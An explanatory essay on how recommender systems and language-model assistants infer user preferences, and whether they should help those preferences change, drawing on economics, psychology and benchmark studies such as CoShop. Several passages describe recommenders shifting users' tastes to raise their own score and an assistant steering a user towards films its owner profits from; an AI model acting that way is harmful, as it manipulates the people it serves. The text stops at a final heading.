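# Whether agents that learn user preferences should also help those preferences change

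## What agents infer from choices, and three ways preferences can move

A preference-learning agent is software that infers what a person wants and acts on that inference. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which picks the films, songs or posts a person sees next. Conversational assistants built on large language models are also preference-learning agents when they keep a record of earlier conversations and fit their answers to it. These agents rely on evidence about the past, but a person's preferences may change. If an agent keeps supplying what she used to choose, it may keep her choosing it. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied whether this happens and what an agent should do about it. They start from the more basic problem of how to infer a preference from a choice.

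### Revealed and stated preference

A preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring X to Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to anyone's mind. The ranking that a person's choices imply is her revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the simplest version, in which X counts as at least as good as Y for her if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The alternative is to ask her what she prefers, and her answer is a stated preference.

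Most economists, unlike Samuelson, treat preferences as states of mind for which choices are evidence, and that evidence can mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest, Erna, politely declines the last piece of fruit, an apple, but would have taken it had there been an orange as well. Taken literally, her choices rank no dessert above an apple and also an apple above no dessert. An observer who knows nothing of table manners would mistake her politeness for an odd taste in fruit. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a general result of this kind by Armstrong and Mindermann: behaviour cannot establish both a person's preferences and how rationally she pursues them without some prior assumption about what people ought to want or do.

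Stated preferences also have faults, since people misreport what they want and the wording of a question can sway the answer. According to Franklin and colleagues, commercial recommenders have largely dropped users' ratings for the more practical reason that past behaviour predicts future behaviour better.

### From a choice to a score

An agent that maximises something needs a number. The usual way to get one from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the predominant approach. It gives each option y in a context x a score r(x, y), and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

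P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. To fit the model, software searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If someone picks film A over film B three times in four, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. A high score on its own therefore does not mean that someone enjoys the option very much.

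Developers of language models use this method to build reward models. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy that should be judged by how well it predicts comparisons that were not in its training data.

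Recommenders often predict actions instead of using comparisons. The social media platform X (2026) has published the code of its main feed, in which a model uses a person's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible reactions to a candidate post. The post's final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for a like or a repost and a negative weight for blocking the author. The platform, then called Twitter, had earlier published a formula of the same form. This was a first for a major social media platform, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.

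An assistant with a memory doesn't need a separate scoring model. It can store what the user said or chose and give that record to the language model with each new request. How well this works depends on what the record contains.

### Telling an agent or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of record for choices under risk. They recruited American adults online and analysed data from 267 of them, after dropping 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote free-form instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 similar pairs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, tried to predict these later choices, one using the subject's first 13 choices and the other using the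 written instructions. The agents' picks could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to write carefully.

The copy given the subject's earlier choices got 74% right, and the copy given written instructions got 71%. A copy with no information about the subject got 65%, so the agents would have got most of their correct answers without knowing anything about the subject. A copy given only two earlier choices did as well as the one given written instructions, provided those choices came from the more difficult pairs.

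The problem was how people wrote their instructions. When Ellis and Huang had Claude draft instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent given those instructions reached 73%, statistically indistinguishable from an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's drafts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones. Subjects whose choices departed from standard expected-utility theory lost the most by writing instructions. A typical departure is to take a sure prize over a gamble and then switch when both become less likely in the same proportion. Each such departure (the experiment could detect up to four per person) was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 for the agent with choices.

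Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Subjects were poor judges of which agent worked better for them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of subjects handed the decision to the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than chance. A rerun with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results, except when choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%, a difference that matters for assistants that hold both kinds of record.

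Ellis and Huang scored both agents against what subjects later chose, which somewhat favours choices over instructions. If someone's instruction describes how she would like to choose, such as more cautiously, it counts as a mistake whenever she doesn't choose that way. They acknowledge that when instructions and choices differ, as with a bias towards immediate rewards, a person's true preference may be unclear.

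*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a related gap between what people say they value in an assistant and how they rate its responses. In the public dataset it uses, 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Features that the survey never mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. People who prioritised a quality did favour models that other users perceived as strong on it. But personal information improved predictions of a user's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all users pooled together improved them by 1.11. The median participant had only six conversations. With so short a record, an assistant's predictions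 about a user rest mostly on what users in general prefer, though personal information might help more with a longer one.

### What the record leaves out

Ellis and Huang's subjects could see the odds and prizes of both lotteries before they chose, but few choices outside a laboratory come with such complete information. For example, a film assistant might have a record of everything Ruth has watched over three years, all of it thrillers. The assistant can infer from this record how she ranks thrillers, but the record is no evidence that she prefers them to family dramas, because the assistant may never have offered her a drama, or she may have scrolled past one without knowing what watching it would be like.

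The Bradley–Terry model makes this gap precise. Ruth's record can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each film and a line between any two she has chosen between. If no line connects the thrillers to the dramas, adding the same amount to every drama's score, however large, doesn't change how well the model fits her record. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of how well a set of comparisons links the options together, and prove an upper bound on the error that gets looser as the links weaken. They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same set. Models trained on the two datasets with the weakest links to the test material were 74% and 75% accurate, and those trained on the other two were 78% and 82% accurate.

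In practice, the software estimates the preferences it hasn't observed. Collaborative filtering, a common technique, assumes that Ruth's tastes resemble those of people who behave as she does, so it bases her score for a drama on how other thriller-watchers responded to it. That score then helps determine what she sees. In X's feed, posts from accounts a user does not follow must first pass a similarity search based largely on their past engagement, and a post too unlike that history never reaches the ranking stage.

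### Discovery, construction and change

Suppose Ruth starts choosing dramas in the fourth year. She may have liked them all along and only found out when a friend put one on. This is preference discovery, in which her taste stays fixed while her knowledge of it improves. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models each good's value to the consumer as a constant she does not know. Each experience gives her a noisy signal of that value and changes only her estimate of it.

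She may also have had no preference until she had to choose. Preference construction means forming a preference where none existed, often while being asked the question or shown the options, and psychologists have found that wording and context can change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a distinction that helps separate construction from discovery. Some gaps in a person's ranking can close in only one way, because the person lacks only knowledge or reflection, while others can close in several ways, and nothing about the person yet determines which.

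Finally, Ruth may have known dramas well and found them dull, then stopped finding them dull. This is preference change, because she understands the options no better than before but now ranks them differently. Learning a fact does not count, since someone who gives up fluoride toothpaste because she no longer believes it prevents cavities still wants healthy teeth as much as before.

Ruth's viewing log shows thrillers and then dramas in each case, so telling the cases apart takes other evidence, ideally from experiments. Under discovery, how viewers come to dramas should make little difference to how much they end up liking them. If the assistant showed a good drama to a random half of viewers like Ruth in the first year and to the other half in the fourth, both groups should end up liking dramas about equally, with most of the surprise in the first few viewings. Under construction, similar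 viewers should settle into different tastes if the assistant randomly varies its descriptions or the films it lists beside the drama. Change requires that Ruth watched dramas and rated them low when she already knew what they were like, and that she now rates the same films higher.

These tests are harder to apply than they sound. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, could explain addiction, habit and fashion. If they were right, every apparent change of taste has another explanation. According to the encyclopedia, this is doubtful, since formal models of belief-driven preference change work only under fairly tight constraints. In a model by Della Lena and colleagues, fixed tastes can also look like constructed preferences. The consumer meets goods in bundles, so she cannot easily tell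 which good pleased her, and her valuations shift and contradict one another much as constructed ones do. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about them, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its own score.

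### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Ruth's assistant could learn more by offering her something other than a thriller, but she might enjoy it less. This is a choice between exploration, which means choosing an uncertain option partly to learn from it, and exploitation, which means choosing what looks best on present evidence.

Suppose Ruth enjoys a typical thriller at seven out of ten. There is a one in four chance that she would enjoy dramas at nine, and a three in four chance that she would enjoy them at four. Her expected enjoyment of a drama tonight is then 5.25, so an assistant that maximizes only tonight's enjoyment will never suggest one. An assistant that plans for 50 evenings should, because although the trial lowers tonight's expected enjoyment by 1.75 points, Ruth gains two points on each of the remaining 49 evenings if she turns out to prefer dramas. At a one in four chance,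 the expected gain over those evenings is 24.5 points.

Regret, in the technical sense, is how much value a person's choices lose compared with the best available ones, whether or not the person feels any loss. If dramas really are nines for Ruth, 50 evenings of thrillers leave her with a regret of 100 points, and she may never notice. Her assistant cannot calculate this from her log, because the log does not include the better option.

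Regret becomes a misleading measure once tastes can change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models a user whose taste drifts towards recommended content that she already leans towards. Keeping regret low for a single such user is almost trivial. The system finds out roughly which half of the range of content she leans towards, picks any item in that half, and recommends it repeatedly. Her total regret soon stops growing because her taste has moved to match the item. Low regret can therefore mean that the system served her very well or that it trained her to like what it had available.

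### Four things an agent might do about change

An agent can try to block change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* offers an algorithm that, given the user's initial preferences and a rich enough stock of content, computes a mix of recommendations that leaves those preferences roughly where they were. A more selective version, which *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) attributes to Carroll and colleagues, has the system estimate its own effect on users and avoid only undesirable shifts. This version needs a baseline, which is how Ruth's tastes would have changed without the agent. Without a baseline, an agent that blocks every change may lock in a taste she would otherwise have outgrown. Blocking also assumes that she has a settled taste to protect. If Ruth hasn't yet discovered that she likes dramas, blocking keeps her from finding out.

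Another policy is for the agent to follow Ruth's preferences, updating its picture of them as her choices change and serving whatever she now seems to want. This leaves open which moment counts as "now". Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report an analysis in which engagement-driven recommenders favour the immediate moment, systems that imitate demonstrations favour early preferences, and training on human feedback favours judgements made after the interaction. The policy also does not distinguish between a taste Ruth developed elsewhere and one the agent gave her.

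An agent makes room for Ruth's preferences to change when it widens what she can try and lets her decide what she likes. Della Lena and colleagues show that an agent can do this without knowing her tastes. In their model, a provider slows learning most effectively by bundling goods that are already popular and often consumed together, and speeds it up by offering combinations that break the usual pattern. For Ruth, that might be a drama without the suspense or actors common to every film she has liked so far.

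The most ambitious course is to choose a particular preference and steer the person towards it. Schools do this when they try to instil fairness, and public health campaigns do it when they discourage smoking. Kanwal and Tran cite education and public health as fields where institutions regard some deliberate shaping of preferences as legitimate. Franklin and colleagues would have an agent consult a person's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about what her preferences should be and how they change. Ruth might tell her assistant that she would like to learn to enjoy slow films. Another assistant might steer her the same way because its owner produces slow films cheaply, and her viewing log would look the same in both cases.

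## Learning one's own tastes by trying things

Ruth can check a film's length and genre before she watches it, but she can't know whether the ending will surprise her until she has seen it. The economist Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. An experience good is a product with features that people can judge only after consuming it, as with most films and restaurant meals. Economists studying these goods have mostly asked how people learn about products. Much the same mathematics describes how people learn what they like, and it helps show what happens to that learning when an agent chooses for them.

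### Learning about brands

Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, modelled shoppers who don't know how good each brand is and find out by using it and by seeing advertisements. A shopper starts with a guess about a brand's quality and a variance that expresses how unsure she is. Each use gives her a noisy signal, since a detergent may remove one stain and fail on the next. She combines the guess and the signals by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is simplest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance:

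precision after N uses = 1/σ₀² + N/σ²

Here σ₀² is the variance of her starting guess and σ² is the variance of the noise in a single use. Her new estimate is an average of the guess and the signals, weighted by their precision, so the order of the signals doesn't affect it.

Two shoppers who start with the same guess about a brand can end up with different opinions of it because one of them had better luck with her first few purchases. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, a survey of the field, find this more plausible than the idea that people are born with brand preferences. The model also offers an explanation of brand loyalty, since a shopper who dislikes risk may stay with a familiar brand even when she expects a less familiar one to be slightly better. However, what she would learn from trying the less familiar brand gives her a reason to buy it.

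Erdem and Keane fitted the learning model to the detergent purchases of 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, who could choose among seven brands, three of them launched during the period. On a measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 7,378, against 7,531 for a standard statistical model in which recent purchases of a brand directly raise the chance of buying it again. A version in which shoppers learn but never plan ahead scored 7,384, so most of the improvement came from learning and little from deliberate experiment. Ching and colleagues still consider it unsettled whether consumers plan ahead in this way.

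A good fit doesn't prove that the households were learning. Ching and colleagues use a result by Gary Chamberlain to explain that if a model allows people to differ in sufficiently complicated ways, those differences can account for any pattern in purchase records that learning could produce. Habit and the nuisance of switching can also make people keep buying the same brand. Osborne's later study of detergent buyers, which the survey describes, allowed for both learning and the nuisance of switching and found evidence of both.

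### Learning about oneself

Ruth may know what a drama contains and still not know how much she would care about it. Dzyabura and Hauser (2019), in *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights*, give the example of a car buyer who discovers on test drives that she had undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. A preference weight is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to a person's enjoyment. With two features, the usual model is

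enjoyment = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + noise

where a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of each feature and w₁ and w₂ are the person's weights. In a linear model like this, Ching and colleagues point out, learning one's weights is mathematically equivalent to learning a product's attributes. But a lesson about a weight travels further than a lesson about one brand of detergent. As Dzyabura and Hauser note, each product a shopper examines can change what she expects from all the others.

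Suppose two features of a film matter to Ruth, suspense and family life. Her starting guess for each weight is 0, with a variance of 1, and the noise in one evening's enjoyment also has a variance of 1. She watches nine thrillers, each with one unit of suspense and no family life. Each film adds 1 to the precision of her estimate of the suspense weight, so the precision rises from 1 to 10 and the variance falls to 0.1. If her enjoyment averaged 2, she now estimates that weight at 18/10, or 1.8. Her estimate of the family-life weight is still 0, and its variance is still 1.

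If one of the nine had been a drama with family life and no suspense, the variance would have been 0.11 for her suspense weight and 0.5 for the other weight. She would have known almost as much about her taste for suspense and been half as uncertain about the other weight.

Most films mix features, and the general rule handles this. If μ is the list of current estimates, Σ the table of their variances and covariances, A the list of a film's features and U the enjoyment it gave, then

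new Σ = (Σ⁻¹ + AAᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

new μ = new Σ × (Σ⁻¹μ + AU/σ²)

If all nine films had contained one unit each of suspense and family life, Ruth would have a good estimate of the sum of her two weights but would have learned nothing about the difference between them. Each weight would still have a variance of about 0.53. A tenth film with only family life would lower the variance to 0.38 for suspense and 0.34 for family life, because it would also help her work out how much of her earlier enjoyment came from suspense. This is why the provider in Della Lena and colleagues' model can slow learning by keeping popular goods bundled.

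### Tastes that people never get round to learning

Ruth might never watch the drama on her own. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig argue that trying something new usually means giving up something you already enjoy, so even a sensible person will leave some things untried. In *Preference Discovery* (2019), they tested how much people explore in an experiment with 646 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

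The subjects spent a budget on invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value for each subject, between 50 and 80 points, which counted towards their pay. At first they saw only a guess at this value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some subjects and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit showed them the true value. Each fruit had a quarter or a half chance of being on sale in any round, while bread was always on sale and always worth 65 points.

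Only 15.9% of subjects with 10 rounds tried every good. With 20 rounds, 50.2% did, although the average subject had seen 98.5% of the goods by then. Three quarters of the 20-round group bought nothing new in their last five rounds. Not experimenting late was partly sensible, since a discovery is of little use when few rounds remain. Even so, 42% of the 20-round group finished without trying every fruit that was better than bread.

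The remaining errors tended to be underestimates. Suppose one fruit is worth 55 to a subject but she guesses 75, while another is worth 75 but she guesses 55. She buys the first, learns its value and stops buying it. She never buys the second, because bread looks better, so she never discovers her mistake. In the first round, the subjects' guesses were about right on average. By round 20, they underestimated the fruits they still hadn't tried by an average of 15 points.

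Subjects lost little in this experiment, earning 95.4% of the possible maximum in round 20. But the design limited their losses, since someone who bought only bread would have earned at least 81% (65 points per unit when the best possible fruit gave 80). Some of the shortfall came from mistakes. In 21% of choices, subjects picked a good they had tried over another available good that they knew to be worth more. Real tastes may be harder to learn, because subjects needed to taste a fruit only once to know its value for certain. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses for houses, jobs and partners, which people cannot sample one unit at a time.

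The experiment by Delaney and colleagues gives a reason to be careful about treating consistent choices as evidence that people know their tastes. Subjects contradicted their earlier choices less often as the rounds went on. But in an earlier version of the paper, which included a formal theory, the researchers predicted that preferences would eventually stabilise, though not necessarily at the true ones.

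### One user who explores and one who follows

If Ruth underestimates how much she would enjoy dramas, an agent could correct her by recommending a good one, or it could steer her away from them even more than she would have steered herself. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo compare a user who makes every choice alone with one who always takes the recommender's advice.

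Both users have fixed preference weights that they don't fully know. They can see a film's search features, such as its genre, before watching, but discover its experience features only by watching. After each film, both update their beliefs by the rule above. The rule has no term for who chose the film, so the two users learn different amounts only because they watch different films.

The self-exploring user chooses by Thompson sampling, a simple method for balancing exploration against exploitation. Each evening she draws a set of weights at random from her current beliefs, then picks the film that scores best under those weights, judging only by search features. For example, after nine thrillers, Ruth's beliefs have mean 1.8 and variance 0.1 for the suspense weight, and mean 0 and variance 1 for the family-life weight. Offered a pure thriller and a pure drama, she would pick the drama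 about 4% of the time, which is also the probability she assigns to the drama being better for her. She explores less as she becomes more certain, but she never rules the drama out completely.

The dependent user watches whatever the recommender picks. The recommender also uses Thompson sampling, and Rafieian and Zuo give it the same goal as the user, so that any harm in the model comes from dependence and not from a conflict of interest. Its advantage is that it has already used other people's ratings to estimate a short list of r numbers for each film that captures what makes viewers' reactions differ, so it has only r weights to learn about a new user. It also doesn't need information about whether a film has a surprise ending, because earlier viewers' ratings already reflect how they reacted to the surprise.

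### When following pays

Rafieian and Zuo compare the two users by regret over T periods. For the self-exploring user,

regret ≥ gT

and for the dependent user,

regret ≤ √(2σ²rHT)

The gap g is the difference in expected enjoyment between the best film for the user and the film she would choose if she knew her own weights perfectly but could see only search features. Better self-knowledge can't close it. It grows as more of her enjoyment depends on experience features and as the number of films increases. As before, σ² is the variance of the noise in her enjoyment.

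H is the Shannon entropy of the recommender's starting beliefs about which film is best for her, and it measures how uncertain those beliefs are. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the films, where p is the probability that a given film is the best one. H is zero when one film is certain to be the best, and ln n when n films are equally likely to be. The self-exploring user also has an upper bound, which is gT plus a square-root term for the time she spends learning her weights.

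Her minimum regret grows in proportion to T, while the dependent user's maximum grows only with the square root of T. If g is above zero, following the recommender must eventually come out ahead. Subtracting one bound from the other shows when this is guaranteed:

g > √(2σ²rH/T)

Rafieian and Zuo use σ = 0.5 and r = 40, values taken from earlier work on film recommendation. With the 3,706 films in their dataset and a recommender that starts with no information about which is best, H is ln 3,706, or about 8.22. Over 1,000 films the dependent user's regret is then at most √(2 × 0.25 × 40 × 8.22 × 1,000), or about 405. Dependence is therefore certain to leave the user better off if the gap is above 405/1,000, or about 0.41 points per film. The threshold would be 1.28 over 100 films and 0.20 over 4,000.

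Watching 1,000 films at two a week takes almost ten years. Following the recommender may become the better choice much sooner, because the calculation compares the worst case for the dependent user with the best case for the other user, who is assumed to know her own tastes from the start. Rafieian and Zuo conclude that depending on a recommender can be rational even for someone who has no trouble searching and no weakness of will.

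Some of the calculation's assumptions also favour the recommender. The recommender already has an accurate summary of every film, while the user exploring alone has no reviews or friends to consult. She also can't use what she learned from trying a film to return to a favourite, because in the model she always chooses by search features. This last restriction matters little for films, which people seldom watch twice in a week, but for restaurants or coffee it would understate how well someone can do alone.

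### What the dependent user fails to learn

Regret measures how well Ruth does with the recommender's help. Rafieian and Zuo define counterfactual regret to measure what she has learned. At each period, they suppose the recommender is missing for that period only, have the user choose using what she has learned so far, and count how much worse her choice is than the best film. They then sum these differences over time. The two measures are the same for the self-exploring user, but a dependent user can have low regret and high counterfactual regret.

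They estimated both with MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings by 6,040 people. They selected 400 test users who had each rated more than 420 films, and withheld each user's ratings of 20 films from the recommender. When a simulated user or the recommender chose one of those 20, Rafieian and Zuo could score the choice using the real person's rating. They described each film by its average rating and 50 common tags, such as "good soundtrack", and treated these as the search features.

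The recommender first learned from each person's ratings in the order she had given them. It soon chose better among the held-out films than a simulated user who was still learning her weights. It also overtook one who knew her weights from the start, which is the advantage that g describes. But this second user's "known" tastes are only the weights on 51 features that best fit her ratings, and a real viewer may know things about herself that no tag records. The gain from the recommender was largest for people with moderately unusual tastes. Average ratings already served mainstream viewers well, and for people with very unusual tastes, the recommender had too few similar people to learn from.

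Rafieian and Zuo then let the two kinds of user choose different films, still from those the real person had rated. Both started by trusting the average rating and giving the tags no weight. The self-exploring users' beliefs moved further from this starting point, but that alone is weak evidence of learning, since a belief can move far in the wrong direction. Counterfactual regret is a better test because it depends on real ratings. When the dependent users had to choose for themselves, they consistently had higher regret than the self-exploring users.

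As a remedy, Rafieian and Zuo tested switching the recommender off at random, so that the user chose for herself for a while and then went back to following its advice. When it was off 30% of the time, users became about as good at choosing alone as those who had never had a recommender, while their overall regret stayed close to that of users who always followed one. (The main text defines the 30% as the chance that the recommender is off, but the pseudo-code in the appendix uses the same symbol for the chance that it is on. The first reading fits better, because they describe the change as a small amount of randomisation.) The example of the nine films suggests why a partial break could be enough. Ruth learns much more about her taste for an unfamiliar feature from the first film that has it than she learns about her taste for suspense from a tenth thriller.

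### How far the simulation reaches

The study used real people's ratings but simulated their learning, so nobody actually went without a recommender for a third of their evenings. Rafieian and Zuo chose Thompson sampling partly because earlier experiments had found that it describes human choices reasonably well. Delaney and colleagues' subjects were less adventurous, and mostly behaved like people who try something only when it already looks better than the safe option. If Ruth is like them, she would learn less on her own than the simulated explorers did, so the recommender would deprive her of less learning. Time without it would also help her less, because she might spend those evenings on thrillers anyway.

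The simulated users also chose among films that real people had already decided to watch. The test leaves out any film that someone might have loved but would never have picked, because she never rated it.

Rafieian and Zuo also assume that watching a film never changes anyone's true preference weights. Their results are therefore evidence that users discover less about their own tastes, but the results don't show whether recommenders also block preference change. Testing that would require a model in which what people watch can change their tastes.

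Some experimental evidence suggests that personalisation can interfere with human learning, though the evidence concerns facts, not tastes. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner had people learn to sort imaginary aliens into categories. According to PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence study finds*, participants clicked on grey boxes to reveal each alien's features, and a personalisation algorithm shaped what some groups saw, while a control group saw a random assortment. As the study's title states, personalisation could lead people to generalise wrongly and be too confident in their conclusions. If the same happens with tastes, people who have learned least about what they like may see little reason to turn the recommender off.

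## Preferences formed in conversation with an agent

Rafieian and Zuo's simulated users have fixed tastes for an agent to learn. Ruth, however, may have no view on slow-building films until an assistant asks her about them, and how it asks could affect what she ends up wanting.

### Answers that depend on the question

Some of the best evidence that people form preferences this way comes from gambling. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about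 equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

When people price a bet, they seem to start from the prize, because both are amounts of money, and adjust too little for the odds. They pay more attention to the odds when choosing between bets, so they may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding using real incentives and many controls, but they reproduced it. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are missing from a chat about what to watch tonight.

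Slovic takes results like these as evidence that people construct their preferences. He draws on work by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe decision makers as adapting their methods to the task. The conclusion applies mainly to complex or unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. After three years of thrillers, Ruth probably already has an opinion of them, but she may need to construct one of slow family dramas.

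This changes the job of whoever asks the question. Slovic and two colleagues argued that people who design surveys on the value of wetlands or clean air should help respondents build an answer rather than try to uncover an existing one. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued similarly that if a doctor's explanation helps to create a patient's preference, the doctor should do this deliberately but without dominating the patient.

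### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something can also make a person like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm reported that after people choose between two objects, they rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that this pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ruth rates two films six out of ten, picks the first, and then rates them seven and five. Her ratings are imprecise, and she probably picked the first film because she already liked it slightly more. Her second pair of ratings may be closer to what she already thought.

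In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 experiments designed to remove this problem, with 2,191 participants in total. They still found that choice had an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on preferences (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that publication bias explained it. According to Kanwal and Tran, choices change preferences most often when the original preference is weak or uncertain. People who ask an assistant to help them choose often have preferences like these.

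Some of these shifts are brief. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision returned to where they started within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. An assistant with a memory could therefore store a preference long after the person has stopped holding it.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Most shopping assistants treat the user as an expert who can say what she wants if asked enough questions. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes a model for users who can't, called CoPref, short for co-constructed preferences.

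Each user in CoPref has a target item, x*. For every feature f, such as a film's genre or pace, her preferred value is whatever value the target has. At turn t of the conversation she has formed a view on only some of these features. They make up her preference state, Sₜ, which starts small and grows when the agent does the right thing for a given feature. There are three kinds of feature:

- She already has a view on a search feature, such as genre, so a question is enough.
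- She needs to see an example before she can form a view on an experience feature, such as whether a film builds tension slowly.
- She needs background knowledge to form a view on a credence feature, such as whether a film passes the Bechdel test (whether two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man). The agent has to explain it.

Examples and explanations also work for search features, but neither can replace the other. When the agent finally recommends items, the user judges them only by the features in her preference state. If Ruth has formed no view on pace, she may not recognise the right film even when it is on the list.

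Economists devised these categories to describe what buyers need in order to judge a product, while CoPref applies them to what buyers need in order to work out their own preferences. CoPref also defines experience more loosely, since its user only has to see an example of the product in the chat, whereas Nelson's consumer has to use it. Seeing an example of a sweater may be nearly as informative as wearing it, but reading about a slow film is much less informative than watching one.

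Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people, mostly young, whom they recruited by word of mouth. Participants imagined buying a sweater and considered ten features, including neckline, material and price. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, every feature that one participant could answer directly was difficult for another.

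In these percentages, any written answer counts as a preference. The researchers didn't randomly vary the examples, so the study can't show whether different sweaters would have led to different answers. They also didn't check whether people held the same view a week later.

People may not always want the kind of help that CoPref prescribes. In a user study in *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants chose the replies they would like from an assistant at different stages of a conversation. They favoured questions about attributes early on and examples once their preferences were more definite. CoPref implies that novices often need examples before they can answer such questions. But the study did not measure which replies helped participants work out what they wanted.

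### Shopping with a simulated novice

Saracay and colleagues tested agents on CoShop, a benchmark they built with 300 simulated users who shop for clothes, films or books in catalogues of 26,637 to 39,050 items. Each user's target is the last item that a real person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A language model plays the user and sees only her current preference state. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items, and it succeeds if the user picks the target.

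Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it worked with a CoPref user. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref users. The five models tested date from early 2026 or before, and their highest score in any product category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes.

Agents sometimes failed because their reports omitted or misdescribed features, so the user couldn't identify the target even when it was among the five. More often, they failed because the conversation hadn't developed the user's preferences. No model helped users form views on more than 54% of the relevant features, and because none volunteered explanations, users couldn't form views on credence features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said.

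When the researchers replaced the agent's descriptions of the items it showed with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. When the agent had access to the user's past ratings, the same model's average fell to 24%. The researchers ran this test on only two models, but the result is a reason for caution about agents that rely on a record of past choices.

The size of the drop from 94.3% depends partly on how CoShop sorts features. A feature counts as a search feature for a person if she bought items with it more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, as an experience feature if she bought them about as often as predicted, and as a credence feature if she bought them less often or the feature is rare. By this rule, every clothes shopper needs to see examples before she knows whether she wants a waterproof garment, and every reader needs a technical explanation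 before she can name an author she wants to read. Real shoppers would often be easier to help, but they also forget and change their minds, which CoPref users never do.

### A target that never moves

CoPref is closer to a model of preference discovery than its name suggests. The target item fixes all the user's preferences before the conversation starts, so the agent can only help her find them. Suppose Ruth's target is a thriller, but the conversation leads her to a drama she comes to love. CoShop would score this as a failure. It can test whether agents help people find their preferences, but not whether they help those preferences change.

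The fixed target also removes the risk that the agent's choice or description of a film will influence the user's preferences. The simulated user reaches the same conclusion about slow films whichever one the agent shows, but Ruth could form a different view if the first one she sees is a masterpiece, or comes with a glowing description, than if it is dull.

### Displayed ratings as anchors

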